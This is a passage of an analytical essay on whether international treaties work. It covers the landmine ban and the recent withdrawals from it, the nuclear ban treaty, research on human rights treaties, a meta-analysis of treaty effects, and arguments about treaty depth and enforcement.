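The stigma on gas and nuclear weapons grew over decades, partly by accident. In the 1990s, campaigners set out to stigmatize the antipersonnel landmine, which explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes near it. It may go off decades after the war has ended.

### How the campaign worked

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025). They had seen what mines did to the communities they worked in. Survivors often spoke for the campaign, and one of them, Tun Channareth of Cambodia, accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

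The campaign blamed landmines themselves, so a government could accept its story without accusing another government. Campaigners also appealed to military interest. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, concluding that mines had rarely made much difference to the fighting.

By October 1996, governments had spent months discussing mines in a forum that required consensus, and had agreed only to restrict them. That month Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Canada prepared the treaty with Austria, Norway, South Africa and other middle powers, outside the usual forum and under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and an easier way for a country under attack to withdraw. The other governments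 refused, and the United States, which could have blocked the text in a consensus forum, did not join.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members must stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty has no standing inspectors. The campaign monitors compliance in a yearly report, so the treaty's chief advocate is also the main source of figures about it.

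Foreign aid also gave poor countries with minefields a practical reason to join the treaty. Donors provided $761 million for clearance and related work in 2024. The United States, which has never joined, was the largest donor.

### What changed on the ground

The mine ban treaty had 166 members at its peak in 2025. Together, 94 of them had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 31 that had finished clearing their land. Greece, however, should have destroyed its stocks by 2008 and still has about 260,000 mines. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, which had hosted the treaty's review conference eight months earlier, of laying new mines along their border, but Cambodia denies it.

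Some countries outside the treaty also held back from making or transferring mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States among the countries that have stopped making them. Of the 12 remaining producers, all non-members in 2025, only four seemed to be active. The campaign did not conclusively document any transfer between states from 1999 until late 2024, when the United States sent mines to Ukraine. Its estimate of non-members' stocks has fallen from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million, but much of that drop may come from correcting the estimate for China. The campaign once put China's stocks at 110 million, and in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million.

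The United States showed the most restraint. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that it made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because the American ban on exports dates from October 1992, the month the campaign began. The restraint was also easy to undo. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo letting American commanders decide where and when to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

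Non-members mostly accept the moral argument. In December 2024, 173 countries voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the landmine treaty, more than have ever belonged to it, and only Russia voted against. India, Pakistan, South Korea, Egypt, Iran and Cuba said they supported its humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. This is good evidence against the claim that a shared moral narrative is sufficient for cooperation, although countries can praise a treaty in a UN debate without committing to anything.

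Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose again with new wars. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, or 19 a day. That was 10 per cent more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine clearance charity. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member. In 2024 home-made mines caused more casualties than any other type, and many of these mines come from armed groups, which can't sign treaties. The totals therefore depend heavily on where wars are happening and are a weak measure of whether members keep their promises.

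### Russia's neighbours leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They wrote that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes.

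Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours.

The moral case had hardly changed. All five countries had voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours had reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty. Even as it left, Finland said it remained "committed to the humanitarian objectives", according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

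The exits closely track the threat from Russia. Of the eight members that shared a land border with Russia, five have left, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty. The other two, Norway and Russia's ally Belarus, remain. None of the treaty's other 158 members has left.

Norway's decision to stay in the treaty is the best evidence that the stigma against mines still had some influence. Its government argued that if countries like Norway weakened their commitment, fighters elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. But staying was also easier for Norway because its border with Russia is short and remote.

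Earlier statements from three of the countries' militaries weaken the military case for leaving. In January 2024 Latvia's army advised against withdrawal. Its commander said that more modern weapons could do the job better, that mines don't stop mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields takes a lot of people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave. The Finnish forces said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Human Rights Watch called the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians.

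The governments may have wanted to send a signal to Moscow, or to keep their policies in line with one another's. They also had new reasons to doubt American protection after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. If the generals were right, a small military advantage, or just the option of one, was enough to outweigh the stigma once governments feared for their countries' survival.

The states that left the landmine treaty faced few diplomatic consequences. At least 22 members publicly expressed concern, and in December 2025 the membership recorded its "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Nobody proposed anything like the trade bans in the ozone treaty. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162 members.

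### Ukraine and cluster munitions

Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the end of its war with Russia. It argued that it had signed the treaty when it could rely on its 1994 security assurances, and that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances. The other members rejected this. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada and the UN also consider the suspension invalid.

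The members have the better legal argument, since a ban on a weapon of war does little good if a war suspends it. But Ukraine is fighting off an invasion by Russia, which isn't bound by the ban and has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine since February 2022. Ukraine received American mines in 2024, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines and that Ukrainian groups were making them with 3D printers. Ukraine also never destroyed about 3.4 million old mines that it was required to destroy by 2010.

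The rule against leaving in wartime formally keeps Ukraine in the treaty, but it may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave. A government that thinks it might one day want mines has to withdraw at least six months before a war starts, so fear of a future war is a reason to leave now.

Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. The Mine Ban Treaty inspired the 2008 convention banning them (MAG, 2026). Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so, and gave much the same reasons as it later gave for leaving the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. By August 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) was reporting threats that countries would buy more of these weapons.

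### The nuclear ban

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign's method. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, where survivors of the bombings of Japan spoke. Many governments were also tired of waiting for the disarmament that the nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2017 a UN conference, which could decide by majority vote, adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and bans having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as hosting another country's weapons.

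The nuclear ban treaty now has 101 signatories and members, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026). Some of these countries have signed but not ratified it, so they are not yet fully bound. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO member. By contrast, every NATO country except the United States belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty before the withdrawals.

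Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and promised to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Kati Juva, a neurologist from Finland, which joined NATO in 2023, made the humanitarian case there for IPPNW, a federation of doctors (IPPNW, 2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund.

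Joining the nuclear ban requires much less of its members than joining the mine ban did. Dozens of countries had mines to destroy, but no member of the nuclear ban had a warhead to give up. South Africa and Kazakhstan, both members, had already got rid of theirs in the 1990s. Nearly all the others had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. Their membership shows that they accept the humanitarian argument, but not that the argument would restrain a government that relies on nuclear weapons.

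### Banks, allies and publics

Supporters reply that the nuclear ban was never going to disarm anyone quickly. They expect it to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that banks stop financing them, allies stop hosting them and voters turn against them. The mine ban offers a partial precedent, since more than a dozen countries voted for the UN resolution before they joined the treaty. The United States also seems to have expected the nuclear ban to have some effect, since in 2020 it wrote to countries that had joined and urged them to withdraw.

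The evidence on whether the nuclear ban treaty has influenced investors is mixed. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changing views in society and internationally. But Norway's state fund had begun excluding such companies by 2006, more than ten years before the treaty. The Dutch peace organisation PAX has counted fewer investors in these companies since 2021, but the value of the remaining investments has grown. A company that can easily find other investors has little reason to change its business.

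Allies became slightly more open to the treaty and then less so. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of its members in 2022 but not to the third in 2025. As with landmines, Russia's war in Ukraine seems to have mattered more than the humanitarian case, which was the same at both meetings.

Public opinion is the evidence most favourable to supporters of the nuclear ban. In a 2019 survey by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, about three quarters of Japanese respondents wanted Japan to join the treaty. Japan also has more survivors of nuclear attack than any other country, and their testimony is the strongest moral evidence for a ban. The Japanese government has still not signed, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for protection against China and North Korea.

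Nuclear-armed states have been spending more on their arsenals, according to Yusupov. Five years is a short time to judge whether the treaty has stigmatized nuclear weapons, and supporters can fairly say that spending might have risen even faster without it. But nobody can test that claim unless supporters say what result would count against it.

### Who has to sign

Both campaigns chose a strict text over the participation of the strongest military powers. For landmines this was probably the right choice. A country that clears the mines from its fields protects its farmers, whether or not Russia and the United States do the same. The 55 million destroyed mines are a gain, even though the largest stockpiles remain outside the treaty.

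Granting the American requests in 1997 might have brought in the United States, and a binding treaty would have been harder to reverse than a policy that one memo could cancel. But other countries with tense borders would have asked for exceptions too. Finland and Poland, which joined only in 2012, might have joined earlier and stayed longer on easier terms, but they would have kept the right to lay mines where they were most likely to want them.

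A softer agreement on mines came out of the consensus talks of 1996. This protocol restricts how armies use mines without banning them, and India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have joined it. Russia has still used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Getting a great power to sign is therefore not enough if the agreement requires little of it or nobody can make it comply.

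The case for a strict text is weaker with nuclear weapons, because the danger comes almost entirely from the nine nuclear-armed states that stayed out of the ban. New START had only two members, but it capped most of the world's long-range warheads for fifteen years. A country can belong to the nuclear ban and still press Washington and Moscow for new limits. The ban also lets a nuclear-armed state join before disarming if it agrees to a timetable for destroying its weapons. Members were still working on how to verify that disarmament when their conference opened, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

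## Pressure from inside: human rights treaties

Human rights treaties limit what a government may do to people inside its own borders. When one government stops torturing prisoners, no other government gains anything directly, and none can sensibly punish a violator by torturing prisoners in return. Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that countries therefore have little reason to police one another. The reciprocity that sustained arms control is almost absent here.

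States have joined anyway. By 2001, the UN convention against torture had 124 members, the covenant on civil and political rights had 147, and the convention on the rights of the child had 191 (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005, *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*).

Side payments don't seem to be the reason. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) reports that she and Richard Nielsen looked for rewards to countries that ratified and found practically none. Ratification brought no extra foreign investment, trade or aid. It didn't bring praise from the US State Department either, which ignored ratification completely in 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008. Moral persuasion remains a possible explanation, but the two best-known alternatives both start from domestic politics.

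### Binding the next government

Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, argues that governments accept international human rights courts because they worry about who will govern after them. Such a court may strike down a government's own laws, but it may also stop a later government from dismantling democracy. That protection matters most to a new democracy with powerful enemies at home. An old democracy would risk having its laws struck down for very little extra security, and a dictator has no democracy to protect.

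He tested this on the talks of 1949–50 that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. Two provisions would give the convention force: a court whose authority every member had to accept, and a right for individuals to bring complaints against their own government. He counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both to be compulsory.

| | Wanted both | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracies dating from 1920–50** | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | |
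| **Older democracies** | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| **Unstable or undemocratic** | | Greece, Turkey |

Britain and most of Scandinavia sided with Greece and Turkey. If belief in human rights had decided the matter, the oldest democracies should have been the keenest to be bound by the convention. Its chief French advocate, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, an opposition politician, had led to an international trial. Most of the governments at the talks could accept that story, and it probably helps to explain why they wanted a convention at all. But the governments that wanted to be bound by it mostly had reason to fear that something similar could happen again at home.

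The sample is only fifteen countries, and France counts as a new democracy only because of the wartime Vichy regime, though Moravcsik says that reclassifying the borderline cases would not change the pattern. The opponents also succeeded at first, because the final text made both provisions optional, but all the members later accepted them.

Simmons finds Moravcsik's account of Europe persuasive but doubts that it applies widely. In her data, the influence of other countries predicts commitment to treaties more consistently than a government's wish to bind its successors, which gives some support to those who stress ideas. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse side with Moravcsik where membership significantly limits what governments can do. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since most UN human rights treaties have no court, and joining a treaty without one does little to bind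 a government.

### A cause to organise around

Simmons attributes the treaties' effect to what citizens do after their government ratifies. People organise to demand a right when they badly want it and have some chance of getting it. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in the treaties, while those in a stable dictatorship want them very much but would probably go to prison for demanding them. She therefore expects treaties to matter most in countries between the two, where the political future is unsettled.

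Suppose a campaign takes 1 unit of effort from its supporters, and they go ahead only if the value of success, measured in the same units, times its probability is greater than 1. Suppose also that a ratified treaty doubles that probability, up to a maximum of 100%.

| | Value of success | Chance without treaty | Expected gain without treaty | Expected gain with treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
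| Stable dictatorship | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Country in transition | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The treaty starts a campaign only in the country in transition.

A treaty might help people press their own government for rights. Ratification forces a subject onto the political agenda, lawyers can cite the text in court, and campaigners can say they are only asking the government to keep its word. Simmons gives examples in *What's Right with Human Rights*. Women's groups in Colombia used the UN convention on discrimination against women to press for reproductive health care, and Japanese women used it to improve their rights at work. Chile agreed to ratify the torture convention in 1988 under its dictator, Augusto Pinochet, and a decade later that convention led to his arrest.

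She also ran an experiment to see whether people hold a government to its treaties. She asked respondents whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. She told half of them that the torture convention prohibited such abuse and that their country had ratified it. This information raised the share answering yes from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia. But the respondents came from one American university and from academic conferences on international relations, so they probably cared more about treaties than most voters do.

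### Does ratification change anything?

Hathaway compiled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in parliament. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. Once she accounted for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, no treaty was reliably associated with better practice across all countries. Most treaties showed no reliable difference, and members of several did worse than expected. She suggests that governments can ratify a treaty to relieve pressure for reform, because other countries reward them for the position they take and rarely check what they do.

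Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that ratified treaties did better than expected on genocide and women in parliament. They also did better on civil liberties if they let individuals complain to the UN. But they did worse than expected on torture, and most of the good results disappeared when she included less complete democracies.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by governments from 1976 to 1999. Countries that had ratified more of the six main human rights treaties were, if anything, more repressive. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. They conclude that governments make empty promises, which activists then use to put pressure on them. The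 effect of activists is harder to establish than the emptiness of the promises, because a government that lets its citizens join international organisations is probably less repressive to begin with.

States often break these treaties. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 83 per cent of states violated the torture convention in an average year between 1987 and 2004. Even among democracies, the share was 77 per cent.

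### Who joins

As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, selection could explain the results, because governments that already mean to behave well may be quicker to join. With human rights treaties, selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful, if abusive governments join to quieten their critics. There is some evidence for both. Simmons found that democracies ratify much more readily than autocracies. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that governments with terrible records ratify at rates similar to those with good ones.

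Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) suggest that a dictator who tortures might sign a human rights treaty to show his opponents how determined he is to stay in power. Signing makes torture riskier for him, and he carries on anyway. Simmons objects that almost every government that tortures denies it, which would defeat the purpose. A dictator who wanted to look ruthless could also do so in much clearer ways.

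Hathaway partly addressed selection by comparing each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries that join a treaty and countries that don't. In this comparison, the link between joining the torture convention and worse torture was no longer statistically significant. That suggests the convention had attracted countries that tortured more, rather than making them worse. For the genocide convention, a link between joining and worse practices appeared only when she compared countries with themselves. She acknowledges that selection could explain her findings.

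Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for each country's past repression and repeated their analysis with earlier years' ratifications. Neither step helps much if a government ratifies because it expects trouble.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons tried to separate the decision to join a treaty from the effects of joining. She first estimated why countries ratify, using influences such as their legal traditions and what their neighbours had done, and then tested whether ratification that arose in this way went with better practice. She found that it did on average for civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and torture, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. This is probably the best attempt of the three, but neighbours often become democratic at about the same time, so a regional wave of reform could produce both the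 ratifications and the improvements. Humanity Journal's *Beth Simmons's realism* makes the general point that she can show only correlation.

### Stricter monitors

The records of abuse are also a problem. Scholars mostly measure abuse from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these reports have become stricter as monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. The European Court of Human Rights similarly said in 1999 that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future.

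This could hide progress. If a country tortured 1,000 prisoners in 1985 and 600 in 2005, but monitors learned of 20 per cent of the cases in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, reported cases would rise from 200 to 300. If the country joined the torture convention in between, the convention would appear to have done harm.

Fariss combined the yearly reports with separate records of genocide, political executions and other mass killing, which researchers revise as they learn more about past events. He treated those records as a fixed standard and let the strictness of the yearly reports vary over time. His estimates cover 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010 and show human rights getting worse until the late 1970s, then improving. With this adjustment, membership of the torture convention was associated with better treatment. His follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*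 (2017), found the same for UN human rights treaties more widely.

The standard for reporting torture became much stricter, while the standard for reporting political imprisonment hardly moved. This supports him, since political prisoners were Amnesty's main concern from the start. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results also fit, because the apparent harm from ratifying treaties halved and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. They had looked for stricter reporting and found none, but they compared reports on 15 countries only three years before and after ratification, too short a period to reveal a drift over decades.

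The model's weak point is that its fixed standard consists of mass killings. If governments killed fewer people but tortured as many as before, the model could wrongly attribute the steady reports of torture to stricter reporting. Cingranelli and Filippov dispute that standards changed at all, and Fariss has answered them in detail. Even if Fariss is right, correcting how scholars measure abuse doesn't account for which countries join, since those that ratify may already be better behaved.

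His work does make the claim that treaties increase repression hard to defend. The evidence now leans towards a modest benefit in some countries.

### Posner's objection

In *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014), the legal scholar Eric Posner concludes that human rights treaties may have improved a few outcomes in a few countries by a "possibly trivial amount". He argues that the treaties are too vague, that foreign governments have no interest in enforcing them, and that no state could afford to honour all the rights they contain, about 300 by his count, up from 20 in 1975. In an essay excerpted in NGO Monitor's *The Case Against Human Rights*, he traces the failure to a mistaken belief that human rights were universal.

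Simmons agrees with much of this, including the point about foreign governments. But she replies that constitutions are vague too, and that Posner counts the same right more than once when it appears in several treaties. She also argues that many rights cost little, and that money spent on one right can help protect another. For example, courts that give fair trials also protect women from discrimination.

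They disagree most sharply about domestic politics. Posner says that people who can force their government to respect rights will do so without a treaty, and that a treaty won't help those who can't. This would be true if pressure were either sufficient or useless, but it comes in degrees. If a government gives way at a pressure of 10 and campaigners can muster 8, a treaty that adds 3 will make it give way, although the treaty would achieve nothing alone. Human rights defenders are hardly neutral, but they are well placed to notice whether treaties help them, and a writer for openDemocracy reports that they repeatedly say international law gives them power.

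Simmons's mechanism can also work without the universal agreement that Posner says was missing, but it needs enough people within one country who want a right and can point to their government's signature on a treaty.

Posner makes a stronger point when he asks what else could have improved human rights. Simmons herself writes that democracy, peace and economic development would do much to improve them on their own, and she doesn't claim that law mattered most.

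### Helsinki, 1975

The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all other European states signed the Helsinki Final Act at a conference in August 1975, as a political promise rather than a treaty. Moscow had wanted such a conference for years because it hoped the West would accept the borders left by the Second World War. The Final Act called those borders "inviolable", though it allowed states to change them peacefully by agreement. In return, West European governments insisted on promises about human rights, family reunions and access to information. These promises made some Soviet leaders nervous, but the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly reassured them that they would still be masters in their own house.

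Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few others set up a group in Moscow to document violations and report them to the governments that had signed it. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents issued a manifesto, Charter 77, that cited the Final Act and two UN covenants their government had ratified. Americans founded Helsinki Watch in 1978 to support such groups, and it later grew into Human Rights Watch.

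At first the Soviet government responded with arrests. Orlov was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and in 1982 the few members of the Moscow group who were still free dissolved it. At that point the Final Act looked like a failure.

But the signatories had also agreed to hold review meetings, where Western diplomats could raise prisoners' cases by name. By the Vienna meeting of 1986 to 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted new talks on conventional forces and a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments required progress on human rights as a condition, and the Soviet Union released many political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign broadcasts.

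Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite a 2001 study in which Daniel Thomas interprets the case much as they interpret their own data. In his account, the communist governments made an empty promise, and activists used it to produce political change. Moravcsik is more cautious. He says that analysts "conjecture" the long-term effect of such declarations, and notes that people who wanted real enforcement later pressed for formal procedures, which they got in Vienna in 1989.

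The Helsinki Final Act shows that governments can sign the same text for opposing reasons, and that the text can later have effects one of them never intended. The signatories shared no moral narrative in 1975. Dissidents and their foreign supporters built one around the text afterwards, so the narrative cannot have caused the agreement.

It is less clear how much that narrative achieved, because the Soviet economy was also failing and Gorbachev chose in 1989 not to send troops to save his allies. Romania's government had signed the same text and still shot demonstrators that December. The dissidents' complaints had the most influence once Moscow wanted something from the governments that repeated them. People also remember Helsinki because communism collapsed, whereas Guatemala's six ratifications are much less well known.

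### Leaving

Moravcsik's theory does not easily explain why Russia joined the European Convention in 1998. In 2000 he gave Russia as an example of a country still in transition that might stay wary of enforceable commitments. Membership didn't keep Russia democratic. In 2015 Russia passed a law allowing its constitutional court to reject the European court's judgments. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, and its membership of the convention ended that September. Many Russians won compensation through the European court, but the court couldn't constrain a government that no longer cared about membership.

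Several countries have also left the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, or moved to leave it. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the court's prosecutor began examining killings there. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, two months after welcoming the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted it to arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that September that they were leaving. The United States, which never joined the court, stopped taking part in the UN Human Rights Council in February 2025. In January 2026 it ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including UN Women.

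Governments have mostly clashed with bodies that can investigate or prosecute people. They rarely try to leave a treaty that has no court. North Korea was an exception when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN, which still lists the country as a party, replied that the covenant has no exit clause.

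## Evidence across many treaties and from laboratory games

It is easy to pick cases that suggest treaties work, such as the ozone layer, or that they don't, such as Guatemala, which ratified six human rights treaties shortly before its abuses became extreme. Statistics on dozens of treaties depend less on which cases are picked, and so do experiments in which researchers set the payoffs.

### What 224 studies found

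In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law at York University in Toronto, published the first synthesis of statistical research on whether treaties work. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team had published its plan in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to choose methods that favoured a particular answer. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that governments have made.

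Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had two of the largest beneficial effects on social outcomes, reducing child labour and making migration easier. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, including an increase in child labour.

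The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was associated with better results. Hoffman concludes that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. If he is right, a treaty that states shared values but provides no penalties will usually change little.

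These results have several weaknesses. To make the studies comparable, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 scores 5, whereas an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 scores only 1. Trade economists can detect even small effects because they have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, but nobody has comparable data on nuclear war. The difference between the trade and security results may therefore come partly from the data. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show whether they work. The human rights studies also rely on reports of abuse that may have become stricter over time, and pooling the studies does not remove that problem.

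The finding on enforcement depends on a narrow definition. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus that enforcement means a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. The treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles had no such provision, but each superpower could punish the other by building the missiles again. So the finding that transparency does not help has little bearing on arms inspections, which work because the other side can react to what it learns. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country cheated on tariffs can similarly retaliate by raising its own against only the country that cheated.

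One result gives some support to people who stress the role of ideas. Treaties seemed to have their largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from the date the treaty became law. The researchers suggest that negotiation itself changes behaviour, through contact between officials and press attention. That is possible, but governments also tend to sign when they are already changing course, which would produce the same pattern.

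### Easy promises

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaty promises, and that the threat of punishment does little to explain this. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments that lack the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. As remedies, they favoured consultation, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They also distrusted sanctions, because only major powers can impose them without partners, and they do so mostly against weak countries.

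Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance was high but think it proves little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a richer district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to promise, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

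They argue that the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant and would cut this to 92 anyway because cleaner machinery is getting cheaper. If it meets a shallow treaty's limit of 90, it complies fully, but the treaty has prevented only 2 tonnes. If a deep treaty sets a limit of 60 and the country gets down only to 70, it violates the treaty but still emits 22 tonnes less than it would have without one.

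Deep treaties are also harder to sustain, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of going back to high tariffs for two periods deters cheating. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of ending the deal permanently cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than about 37 per cent.

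Downs and colleagues' evidence from arms control is mixed. SALT II, which the superpowers broadly kept to, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The more ambitious naval treaty of the 1920s had far more violations, many of them deliberate. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent heavier than announced. But the missile treaty of 1987 and START I made deep cuts without formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done otherwise, because its political system was disappearing. This answer is weak for the 1987 treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union ended.

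Trade offers a better example of enforcement growing stronger as commitments deepen. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper rules in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, which authorised retaliation automatically unless every member objected. The European Union similarly gave its court more power as its members took on more obligations.

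Downs and colleagues also call the ozone treaty shallow, because most of the cuts in CFCs came before it took effect. They wrote before developing countries made most of their cuts, and the treaty's funding and trade bans probably contributed more to those cuts than to the earlier ones.

Their main criticism of the Chayeses is right, since a high rate of compliance doesn't show that states would also keep difficult promises. But it doesn't prove that enforcement makes deep treaties possible. European governments may have accepted a strong court because they already trusted one another. Even if a treaty mainly attracts states that already intend to comply, it can still change what they do after they join. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them.

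### A disaster at a known distance

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different rules. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at a German university played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15, or in some groups a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

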